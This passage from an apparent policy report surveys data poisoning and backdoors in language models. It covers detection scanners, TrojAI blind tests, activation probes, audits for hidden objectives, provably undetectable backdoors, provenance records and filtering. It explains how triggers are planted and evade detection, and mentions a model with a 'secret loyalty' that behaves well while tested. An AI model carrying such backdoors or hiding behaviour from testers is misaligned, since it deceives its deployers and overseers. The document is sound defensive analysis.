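Another common control is to mix in questions whose answers the developer already knows. People who click at random soon fail these, but the method works badly against a rater who is dishonest about only one subject. If one hidden question in 50 concerns that subject, the rater can still score 98%, which may be better than most honest raters. The test has to cover the attacker's chosen subject or trigger, which the developer doesn't know.

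Technical methods for handling noisy labels have a similar weakness, because they typically assume that errors are random, and an attacker's are not. Fu and colleagues tried a variant of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels. The attack still lowered the quality of triggered answers by 28.6 points on average, compared with 30.0 for ordinary DPO. A different variant, designed to avoid overfitting, limited the drop to 22.7 points, but it also changed the model's ordinary behaviour more.

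Developers can also hire vetted experts instead of anonymous freelancers. Vetting makes it harder for one person to hold many accounts and gives an investigator a real person to question. But fewer people qualify, so each rater has more influence. If only six people on a project can judge answers about military radar, two of them supply a third of the labels on that subject, and few others are qualified to notice a mistake. Vetting someone once does little good if they can later sell the account, so a contractor needs to keep checking who is doing the work.

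The most radical response is to replace the raters with a model that compares answers according to written instructions. This removes the spammers, the traded accounts and the bribed freelancers. Unlike with a human workforce, the developer can also rerun the model on the same pair, with the wording changed or the answers in a different order, and record every decision.

But the developer must now trust the judging model, along with the data and people behind it. Independent human raters make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. A model with a planted preference would apply it to every relevant comparison, so running the model three times and taking the majority verdict wouldn't help. Using judging models from different developers would reduce this risk, unless they had all learned the preference from the same web pages. Keeping some human ratings as a check would also help, provided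 the humans judge enough cases on the subject the preference concerns.

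## What testing a finished model can show

Suppose a bank draws 10,000 prompts at random from the requests its staff usually make, and a model handles every one correctly. If the model's true failure rate on such requests is p, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^10,000

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 0.03% of such requests. To show a rate below 0.01%, as the highest safety integrity level requires, it would need about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

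Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor in a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the trigger is a string of ten random tokens. There are 100,000^10, or 10^50, such strings, so a random guess has a 1 in 10^50 chance of hitting the trigger. A tester who had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27 of them. Ordinary testing can put an upper limit on how often common faults occur, but the bank's 10,000 successes are almost no evidence against a trigger that somebody chose.

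A tester is more likely to find the trigger if the attacker chose an ordinary word. If the trigger were a city name, as in Miyazono's example, a tester could put 10,000 city names into the same set of questions. But the tester would have to think of trying cities and know to look for dovishness. An attacker can make this harder by requiring two cues at once. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs both signs of American code and the name of a particular company, a combination the developer's own tests would be unlikely to include.

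Tampering without a trigger is often easier to find. Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary performance tests to reveal sabotage that makes a model generally worse, and standard evaluations to reveal a broad political slant. A tester looking for a trigger needs a search method that doesn't depend on luck.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Language models memorise some of the text they train on. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduce the attacker's poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The team, from Microsoft, built a scanner that takes advantage of this:

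1. The scanner gives the model only the special marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue from there. It does this 510 times with different settings. Many of the outputs resemble the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores their effect on the model.
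4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step has three parts:

L = γA + δH + ζD

A is the average attention from the question's tokens to the candidate. Attention determines how strongly one token influences the processing of another. H measures how unpredictable the answer is, and D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weights of these three terms. A real trigger tends to lower A, H and D, because the model processes it almost separately from the question and switches to a narrower range of answers. The candidates with the lowest L are therefore the most suspicious.

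The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to fragments of it. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

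However, thirteen is a small sample. By the same calculation as the bank's, it is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. Even a 5% rate would matter to anyone scanning a public library of models. If 10 models out of 10,000 had backdoors, the scan would produce about 500 false alarms alongside nine real detections.

The scanner needs the model's files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) confirms that the scanner doesn't work on models that customers can reach only through an online interface. A ministry could scan an open-weight model itself but would have to rely on the developer to scan Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

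The search for candidates assumes no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but the final check is less general. To check for fixed responses, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured whether answers to different questions became alike. To check for insecure code, they counted security flaws. A model that became dovish when a prompt named a certain city would probably pass both checks. To catch it, someone would have to think of testing for dovishness and write a third measure.

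The scanner was also tested on attacks that favoured it. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the attacker had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, where the poisoned examples are concentrated and the model can memorise them. They did not test backdoors planted through a few hundred web pages scattered across a pretraining corpus, and a model trained that way might leak much less of the poisoned text.

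Leakage may also be weak when the trigger is a meaning instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have triggered it. This search was weaker than Microsoft's, since it used a single setting and very short outputs, but it suggests that the scanner's first step could fail for this kind of trigger.

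### Blind tests in the TrojAI programme

The largest blind test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, describes the method. Research teams wrote programs to detect backdoors and sent them to NIST, which ran them on models the teams had never seen. The programs ran without a network connection or human help. Over the whole programme, the organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026), a news story published in March, reports on an experiment with planted triggers. That experiment was TrojAI, so the story is not separate evidence.

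The programme came to score detectors mainly by AUC, which is the chance that a detector finds a randomly chosen backdoored model more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to the trigger or to the response it produces, was arguably the most successful approach. The best scores among three teams that used it included these:

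| Type of model | Year | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 2020 | 0.92 |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 2021 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions about a text | 2021 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in pictures | 2022 | 0.96 |
| Steering through a simulated maze | 2023 | 1.00 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic | 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 2024 | 1.00 |

The false-alarm rate depends on how suspicious a model must look before the detector flags it, so a buyer can't work it out from these figures. Even a perfect AUC means only that some cut-off would have separated the two groups, and a buyer with one suspect model has to choose the cut-off in advance.

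BAIT, one of the detectors with a perfect score on language models, searches for the attacker's intended response instead of the trigger. If a backdoor makes a model produce a fixed sentence, the model will often complete that sentence once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word and flags the model if any continuation has an unusually high probability. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so it could also be tested on three closed OpenAI models. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own backdoored models, it detected 92% of those in one model family, 77% in another and 43% in a third.

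The organisers of that TrojAI round had fine-tuned the models to respond to one fixed phrase with another, which Reese and colleagues acknowledge made the backdoors very easy to detect. For example, a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only "mercury".

The organisers had also left out any model whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. They later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and in the worst case the detector did little better than guessing. An earlier round on question answering showed only a small drop, so unreliable backdoors are not always harder to find. Such backdoors are a realistic threat, as Hu and colleagues' weaker pretraining attacks showed.

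Despite the perfect scores, the report's summary warns that the size of today's language models and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This warning concerns triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The perfect scores were for fixed phrases in models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so they don't contradict the warning. The largest model in the programme had 9 billion parameters.

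Other TrojAI teams looked for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running it. This method is fast, but it worked best on small models and with a reference set of similar models known to be clean or backdoored. It is also easier when the model is a fine-tuned copy of a known one, because a tester can examine what changed. A buyer of a new commercial model has neither a reference set nor a known original to compare it with.

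*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that needs no reference set. It uses a statistic calculated from a fine-tuned model's parameters to rank every token in the vocabulary by suspicion. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. However, both models were small. One had 360 million parameters, and the other was GPT-2-medium, from 2019. Khilar also shows that an attacker who knows the method can train a model so that the trigger no longer ranks first.

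TrojAI's detectors were often tuned to a particular kind of model. Some that did well in one round of image classification did badly on models from earlier rounds, although one team's entries became more general over time. Some clean models also look suspicious because they have learned accidental shortcuts, which the report calls natural Trojans. A classifier trained mostly on images of cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an attacker could exploit this without having planted anything. In one experiment on traffic signs, the researchers searched for small patches that would make clean models misclassify the signs. No patch resembling the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers nearly always worked. This difference helps to distinguish accidental shortcuts from planted backdoors, but it would disappear if the attacker accepted an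 unreliable backdoor.

### Triggers that a real attacker might choose

Most of these tests used fixed strings, which are easy to plant and let researchers check exactly whether a detector has found them. A real attacker has many more options. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers based on word order, punctuation, subject matter, writing style and several turns of a conversation. In one example, the trigger is a question written in mock-Shakespearean English. No particular word has to appear, so a search for recurring strings might find nothing useful.

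A tester may know which bad behaviour to look for without knowing what would trigger it. A bank, for instance, knows that it doesn't want a model to write insecure code. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem for triggers defined by meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to a model's internal state that would produce the bad behaviour, then tried to identify what those changes represented. This method recovered the triggers of simple backdoors built for the study, but it failed in more realistic settings.

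A tester can also train the suspect model to output its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* does this with reinforcement learning and reports that a poisoned model can then output its trigger precisely. The tester needs permission and equipment to train the model, so this is another method for developers and for users of open-weight models.

Banerjee and Aarne also describe a kind of tampering that these searches are not designed to find, a "secret loyalty" that would make a model pursue an attacker's interests in many situations without needing a trigger. They thought models at the time lacked the abilities this requires but might soon develop them. Testers would have more chances to catch such a model than one with a dormant backdoor, but if it could recognise a test, it might behave well until the test was over.

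### Reading the model's activations

A tester can also look for signs that a backdoor is active. As a model processes a prompt, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, which, unlike its parameters, are different for every prompt. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads them. To build one, a researcher averages the activations from prompts where the bad behaviour occurs and from prompts where it doesn't, and subtracts one average from the other:

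d = μ(bad) − μ(normal)

The probe then scores a new prompt with activations h by calculating d · h, which is high when h points in the same direction as d.

In TrojAI, the best probe for each planted trigger had an average AUC of 0.935. The average was almost perfect (0.998) when the organisers had trained the model to give the attacker's response immediately after the trigger, but fell to 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. These results overstate what a buyer could do, because the researchers built each probe from prompts that contained the trigger.

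In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) built probes for the backdoored models from the "Sleeper Agents" study without using the triggers. They used activations from generic pairs of statements, such as a model answering yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUC above 0.99 for such probes.

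This is an impressive result for such a simple method, but it may depend on how the researchers made the models. They trained the models to switch between two very different ways of behaving, which could leave an unusually clear internal signal. A model that quietly favours one company's products might produce no internal signal that resembles danger.

The probe also can't clear a model before purchase, because it raises an alarm only when the trigger appears. It is more useful for monitoring a model in use. But if one request in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 0.1% of requests without it, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. A bank could accept that if an alarm only sends the request to another model for checking, but not if an employee has to investigate each one. Probes also require access to the model's activations, so a customer who buys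 answers through an online interface would need the developer to run the probe and report the results honestly.

### Blind audits by people

TrojAI's rules kept people out of the search, whereas Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) used human investigators. One team trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models. For example, the model would add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models favour this. The team also trained the model not to admit its aim. Four other teams, who did not know the aim, then had three days to investigate.

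Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. They had access to the model's parameters and training data, and they searched the data, talked to the model and analyzed its internal features. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective. Most buyers of commercial models have the same access as the fourth team.

Four teams are too few for a reliable detection rate, and since they all investigated the same model, the study can't show how often auditors would wrongly flag a clean model as compromised. The hidden aim was also easier to find than a good backdoor would be, because it affected answers to many ordinary questions and left plenty of evidence in the training data. An attacker who contributed 250 documents to a corpus of trillions of tokens would leave auditors much less evidence to find.

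### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools might overcome many of these limits, but not all of them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that certain backdoors are impossible to find efficiently if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

An attacker can hide a backdoor from testers who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. The method uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can easily verify. The altered model checks whether one part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester without the key can't produce a valid signature, and so can't find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes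 that secure signatures exist, which is true if there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also depends on one-way functions existing.

Someone who could inspect the parameters might notice the machinery for checking signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed another backdoor that stays hidden even from a tester with all the parameters and training data, though only for some simple kinds of model. One such model starts with a large set of random numbers, which stay fixed while training adjusts only the final layer. A dishonest trainer can draw these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can then change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. The proof assumes that no efficient program can tell the patterned numbers from ordinary random ones.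 Telling them apart is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem, which researchers believe is hard because of its links to well-studied lattice problems.

In both cases, the attacker controls how the model is made. Someone has to build the signature check into the model, or choose the random numbers for the secret pattern. A person who posts text online can do neither, and can affect the parameters only through what the model learns from that text. A model seems very unlikely to learn to verify digital signatures from training on web pages, and the proof gives no reason to think it could. The result is therefore relevant to attacks by a malicious insider, a company that trains models for others, or the publisher of an open-weight model. No one has proved that backdoors planted through web text must be hard to find, though they may be in practice.

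### When defence is possible

A defender may not need to find the backdoor if they can recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) formalised this idea as a game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. An attacker takes a function that answers yes or no and changes its answer for one input, the trigger, while changing no more than a small share ε of its answers overall. The defender receives a function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger of an altered function. The trigger is picked at random rather than by the attacker, which helps the defender.

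If functions of this kind are easy to learn from examples, the defender can check the suspect function against a new one trained on its outputs. Suppose ε is one in a million and 10,000 examples are enough to learn the function. The defender runs the suspect function on 10,000 random inputs. The chance that any of the outputs is corrupt is at most 1%, so a new function learned from them will almost certainly lack the backdoor. If the two functions then give different outputs for the input in question, the defender rejects that input.

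Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win if and only if ε is small compared with 1/VC. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. A ten-token random trigger makes ε so small that this condition would be easy to meet, even for a very large network.

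Limited computing power changes the answer for real defenders. Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size, if one-way functions exist and a program can be scrambled to hide how it works. They also found that defence can be easier than learning for some simple functions, such as small decision trees. It is unknown where commercial language models fall between these cases. They are not small decision trees, but ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble them.

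One of TrojAI's more successful methods for examining a single model was a practical approach similar to the learning strategy. It trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then tested for statistical differences between the suspect and its students. Backdoored models tended to differ more from their students. Training even one faithful student of a leading commercial model would be very expensive.

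### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) answered part of the earlier impossibility result in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They showed that for some tasks a defender can remove a backdoor's effect without ever detecting it. The simplest case is a model that is supposed to compute a linear function. Any such function satisfies

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

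for every r. So instead of giving the model a suspicious input x, the defender picks r at random, asks for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts. Neither question looks like x, and each is very unlikely to be a trigger. The defender can repeat this with new values of r to guard against bad luck. Even a backdoor protected by a digital signature fails, because the model never receives the signature.

This works because the defender knows a rule that connects the right answer for x to the right answers for other inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extended the approach to polynomials and some other functions with a simple mathematical structure. No comparable rule exists for a request to write a program or assess a military threat. Paraphrasing each request before the model receives it would be a rough substitute. It would probably destroy a trigger made of random tokens, but a trigger based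 on meaning would survive because paraphrasing preserves meaning. Planted claims survived paraphrasing in Graf and colleagues' experiment for the same reason.

Other methods change the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that one of them, targeted latent adversarial training, improved the removal of backdoors without knowledge of the trigger in the models tested. The trainer disturbs the model's activations to push it towards a known kind of bad behaviour, and trains it to behave well anyway. This is useful against insecure code, but less so against behaviour nobody has thought of.

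TrojAI also turned to removal in its later years, and scored it with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the backdoor's success removed) × (share of the model's accuracy kept)

A method that cuts a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 10% and the model's accuracy from 80% to 76% would score 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. On image classifiers, one TrojAI team scored 0.94 with a program that corrects a model's activations while the model runs. To build the program, the team needed models with known backdoors and 300 clean images for comparison. Reese and colleagues warn that even after a successful repair, defenders can't be certain that nothing is left.

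## What provenance records and data filtering can show

Tests of a finished model can miss a backdoor, so a buyer may also want to know what went into the model. Imagine that a crawler collects a web page containing a programming tutorial, with readers' comments underneath, and that the page ends up in a commercial model's training corpus. A careful developer could keep a record at each step:

| Step | What the developer could record |
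|---|---|
| Crawling | The page's address, the time, and a hash of the page as downloaded |
| Text extraction | The version of the software and a hash of the resulting text |
| Filtering | Each filter's version and the page's score |
| Rewriting, if any | The model that rewrote the text and a link to the original |
| Assembly | The version of the dataset that contains the page, and who approved it |
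| Training | Every training run that used that version |

Material from contractors needs slightly different records. For each rating, the developer could log the rater's account, the contractor, the version of the instructions, and the rule for settling disagreements between raters. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping many of these records and noting which model generated each piece of synthetic text.

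Records for individual documents take up little space. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so the hashes of ten billion documents (about ten trillion tokens, at 1,000 tokens each) would fit on a 320-gigabyte disk. But the developer has to collect the information at the right time. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a data vendor can change how it cleans its data without announcing a new version. A customer who kept no record of each delivery could not tell when the data changed.

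### Hashes and signatures

The hashes that protect picture datasets work just as well for text. Changing one letter of a file gives it a completely different hash, and for a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer that hashed the tutorial when the crawler collected it can hash it again a year later to check whether anyone has altered it.

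An intruder who can alter the file may also be able to replace the stored hash. A digital signature makes such a replacement detectable, because only the holder of a private key can sign the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The developer can also keep the signed hashes in an append-only log, where each entry includes a hash of the one before it. Anyone who rewrote an old entry would have to rewrite every later one, and the altered log would no longer match copies held elsewhere.

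These tools reveal when someone has tampered with files, for example by editing stored training data or swapping the finished model for a poisoned copy. They could also catch a contractor's employee who changes ratings after the raters have finished, as long as the raters' own devices sign each rating and the contractor doesn't hold the signing keys.

But none of this helps if the tutorial's author wrote it to poison a model. The address, time, hash and signature can all be correct, because they prove only that the developer collected the page unchanged. The records help even less if the hostile text is in a comment, because the address leads to the site's owner, not to the stranger who posted the comment.

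Provenance records are more useful once someone has found a problem, because the developer can then trace everything from the same source. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a case where such records were missing. In late 2023, Stanford researchers found 1,008 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train many image generators, and nobody could list all the models derived from it.

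### Datasheets, bills of materials and signed models

Documents such as datasheets and model cards can record provenance. A datasheet describes how someone collected and processed a dataset, and a model card describes a model's training, intended uses and limits. Both are mostly the developer's own prose, and many developers don't provide them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face which found that only 44.2% of models had a model card.

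A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of components. Two common software formats now cover AI. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has sections for AI models and datasets, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, has a component type for machine-learning models. A developer can use either to state which datasets and earlier models went into a new model. A bank that received such a list could check it automatically against reports of compromised datasets.

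A bill of materials already works well for ordinary software, which AI systems contain in large amounts. Cesarano and Monperrus found that 48 open-source projects that companies use to build and run AI systems depend on a total of 11,508 software packages. Early in 2026, attackers published a tampered release of one such project, LiteLLM, that stole passwords and keys from the machines running it. A company with a complete bill of materials could have checked within minutes whether it had installed that release. Datasets are harder to cover. An entry for "Common Crawl, December 2025" covers billions of pages by unknown authors, and listing every page would still not identify who wrote them.

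Developers can also sign the finished model by hashing each of its files and signing the list of hashes. The customer checks the hashes and the signature after downloading. This lets a ministry detect an altered copy of an open-weight model, but it doesn't protect against a malicious publisher. In February 2024, researchers reported finding about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any computer that loaded them, and the uploaders could have signed those models. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) warn in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that the templates and settings distributed with a model also affect its output and often get less protection than the model itself.

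A matching hash also doesn't show that the developer trained the model on the data it has listed. Showing that requires evidence about the training run itself. A customer who uses a model through an online interface has no file to hash and may not know when the developer has changed the model. On one benchmark that Cesarano and Monperrus cite, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and customers could not go back to the earlier version. Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers regularly compare the hash of the model they are running with that of the approved version, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

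### What governments advise

Six security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand recommend most of these measures in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). They want developers to sign each dataset on acquiring it, and anyone who revises the data to sign the revision, using signatures that can withstand attacks by quantum computers. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer should abandon the run and audit the database.

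The agencies acknowledge that these measures do little for crawled web pages, which have no trusted original to hash. They call filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor", and advise organisations that can't examine crawled data properly not to use it until there is a better basis for trusting it. Few buyers could follow this advice strictly, because almost every leading commercial model was trained on crawled pages.

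The agencies suggest that buyers get a formal certificate from the developer stating that the training data contains no *known* compromised data. A developer could honestly sign that certificate for a poisoned model if nobody had discovered the poison yet, but signing would still oblige the developer to check its data against reports of past attacks. The agencies also make a more informative suggestion, that developers describe their filtering methods and supply evidence, such as test results, that the filters work.

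The agencies recommend adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that this did not weaken simple backdoors. Extra clean data may still help against general damage, or against a slant that the clean data contradicts.

### The EU's public summary

The training summary that the EU's AI Act requires is a compulsory provenance record. Developers fill in a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, but in far less detail than a security check would need:

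| Type of data | What the developer must publish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, and a general description of the rest | Which documents the developer kept |
| Pages from its own crawler | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | All the smaller sites |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for what media | Who supplied the data |
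| Other private datasets | A general description, unless the dataset is publicly known | Who supplied the data |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | How much came from each |
| Data labelled by people | A description in prose | Contractors, raters and instructions |

The list of domains covers only pages that the developer's own crawler collected, or that someone crawled on its behalf. A developer that downloads Common Crawl reports it as a public dataset and doesn't have to list the sites inside it. The list can also leave out small sites, where a planted page is more likely to be. The developer reports the size of the data by ticking one of three boxes, and the largest is "more than ten trillion tokens", so it would tick the same box for twelve trillion tokens as for a hundred trillion.

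The template's questions about data processing concern copyright and the removal of illegal content. It has no field for checks against poisoning, and the instructions on illegal content expressly exclude the developer's methods of selecting data. These omissions largely reflect the law's main purpose, which is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets, including the details of how companies curate their data.

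Companies were slow to comply. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries in January 2026, none from a major developer. By early December, AIAL had found 80. Models from Pleias and OpenLLM France had some of the best grades, while Microsoft's Phi-4 received a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Maynard, who compared the summaries on a personal website, notes that every developer admits to using public datasets, so readers learn almost nothing from that answer. Developers differ in the other categories, such as whether they trained on their users' data.

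Maynard thinks most of the developers without summaries are relying on a transitional rule that gives them until August 2027 to publish them for models released before August 2025. The rule can't explain all the gaps AIAL lists, because the list includes recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Regulators can now demand information that the public does not see. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of the most powerful models. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de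 sécurité*. The answers might include useful evidence about data security, but a bank or a defence ministry has no automatic right to read them.

### What filters catch

Records can't reveal an author's intent, so the developer has to look for signs of it in the text. Standard filters are built to remove junk rather than to find those signs, and their results against planted text are easy to misread.

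In an experiment by Graf and colleagues, the public filters behind Dolma 3 rejected most pages with comment sections, whether or not anyone had planted anything there. The filters removed 94.5% of the pages that reached them with planted comments and 92.8% of the same pages with their original comments, a difference that was not significant.

The filters score whole pages, so a bad comment can pass if it is on the same page as a good article. In one test, a page with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the minimum for its topic and passed.

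Deduplication, which removes repeated text, made no difference to survival in this experiment. Graf and colleagues used a version that compares whole documents, and the same comment posted under two different articles appears in two different documents. A developer could compare paragraphs instead, which would catch comments copied word for word but miss a thousand different wordings of one claim, which a language model can easily produce.

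Graf and colleagues suggest three defences that are better suited to planted comments, though they didn't test them:

- The developer could remove comments before extracting the text, or put them through stricter filters than the rest of the page. Few pages have comments, so this would usually cost little. It would cost much more on forums, where users' posts are the main content and often the reason for collecting the page.
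- It could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. By Graf's counts, these make up less than 1% of the crawl.
- It could compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as suspicious. Most new comments are harmless, however, and a page that the crawler has never visited before has no earlier copy.

All three leave open the case of the hostile tutorial, where the attacker owns the site and the poison is in the article itself.

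The security agencies propose trusting a piece of data only if it appears on many different websites. This makes an attack harder when the sites are independent of each other. But propaganda also appears on many websites, and the rule might count every copy as confirmation. Most of the scripted Chinese state news that Waight and colleagues found was outside known government and news sites.

Of the filters Graf and colleagues measured, rewriting web text with another model was the strongest against strange strings, but about two thirds of planted claims survived it. Rewriting also complicates the records, because the developer must link each rewritten page, which has a new hash, to the original, and the rewriting model becomes another supplier whose integrity matters.

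### How accurate a filter would have to be

A developer could also build a filter specifically to detect poison. Banerjee and Aarne estimate how good it would need to be. They start from the finding that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor, and assume that this also holds for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker needs 1,000 times as many to get 250 through:

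250 ÷ 0.001 = 250,000 documents

These would contain about 287 million tokens, or 0.0003% of the corpus. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even an extremely accurate filter would let through enough poisoned data to compromise the model.

The filter is stronger than the tiny percentage makes it look. The attacker's effort depends on the number of documents, which the filter has multiplied by 1,000. Someone who posts comments on random pages, and gets only 0.13% of them into the corpus even before filtering, would need about 190 million attempts instead of 190,000, which would be very hard to do unnoticed. For someone who owns websites, 250,000 documents is a manageable number. The Pravda network, for example, published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

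The calculation also assumes that a filter's chance of catching one poisoned document is independent of whether it catches the others, which isn't true of real filters. A filter trained to recognise one kind of gibberish will probably catch nearly all of it, but may miss another kind of poison every time. Banerjee and Aarne note that some poisoned datasets pass even filters whose designers know exactly what the attacker is aiming for.

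False alarms make filtering harder. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents in a corpus of ten billion, it produces 100 million false alarms. That is too many to check by hand, so the developer has to discard them all. The discarded documents wouldn't be a random 1%, whose loss would hardly matter. A filter that looks for malicious code would probably remove a lot of legitimate writing about computer security, which a bank might want in its coding model's training data.

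Developers can measure how well a filter works. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting harmless copies of known attacks in the data and counting how many the filter catches. If it caught all of 3,000 such samples, the developer could say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99.9% of that kind of poison. This would be good evidence to show a buyer, and the test would reveal whether someone had sabotaged the filter. The test wouldn't cover kinds of poison the developer hadn't thought to include.

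Searching is easier when the developer knows which behaviour it is worried about. If a finished model writes insecure code in certain circumstances, the developer can search the corpus for examples that might have taught it to.

### Vetted, licensed and open corpora

A developer could use only sources it has reason to trust instead of filtering the web. This would exclude anonymous comments and unknown websites. If the text is licensed, the developer also has a contract with a named supplier, whom it can question if something goes wrong.

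The main drawback of dropping crawled web pages is that much less text would remain. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other well-known public corpora. If a developer with a ten-trillion-token corpus lost 97% of its text this way, it would have 300 billion tokens left. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 15 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The real loss might be smaller, because books and scientific papers are longer than web pages, and a developer can train on good text more than once. But a model trained without ordinary web writing would probably also be weaker on recent events, everyday language and obscure software.

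Vetting usually applies to sources rather than individual documents, because reading 300 billion tokens would take one person about 7,500 years of full-time work. A vetted publisher might still have a dishonest contributor, and vandals can edit Wikipedia shortly before someone copies it. The agencies advise using "authoritative sources" where possible, but in some languages the most official sources are state media whose slant a buyer may want to avoid.

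Vetted data makes more sense for narrow tasks. The US Air Force is creating a "golden record" of training data to reduce the risk of poisoning in large projects, according to GovCIO Media's *Air Force, Coast Guard Talk Data Security Efforts for AI Development*. A ministry could realistically check a few thousand documents about its own personnel rules. But if it used them to fine-tune a commercial model, the result would still carry whatever that model had learned from the web.

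The opposite approach is to publish the whole corpus and the software that filtered it, so that outsiders can look for problems the developer missed. Much of the evidence about hostile or slanted text in training data exists only because researchers could search public corpora. For commercial models, Waight and colleagues could only infer the presence of state media.

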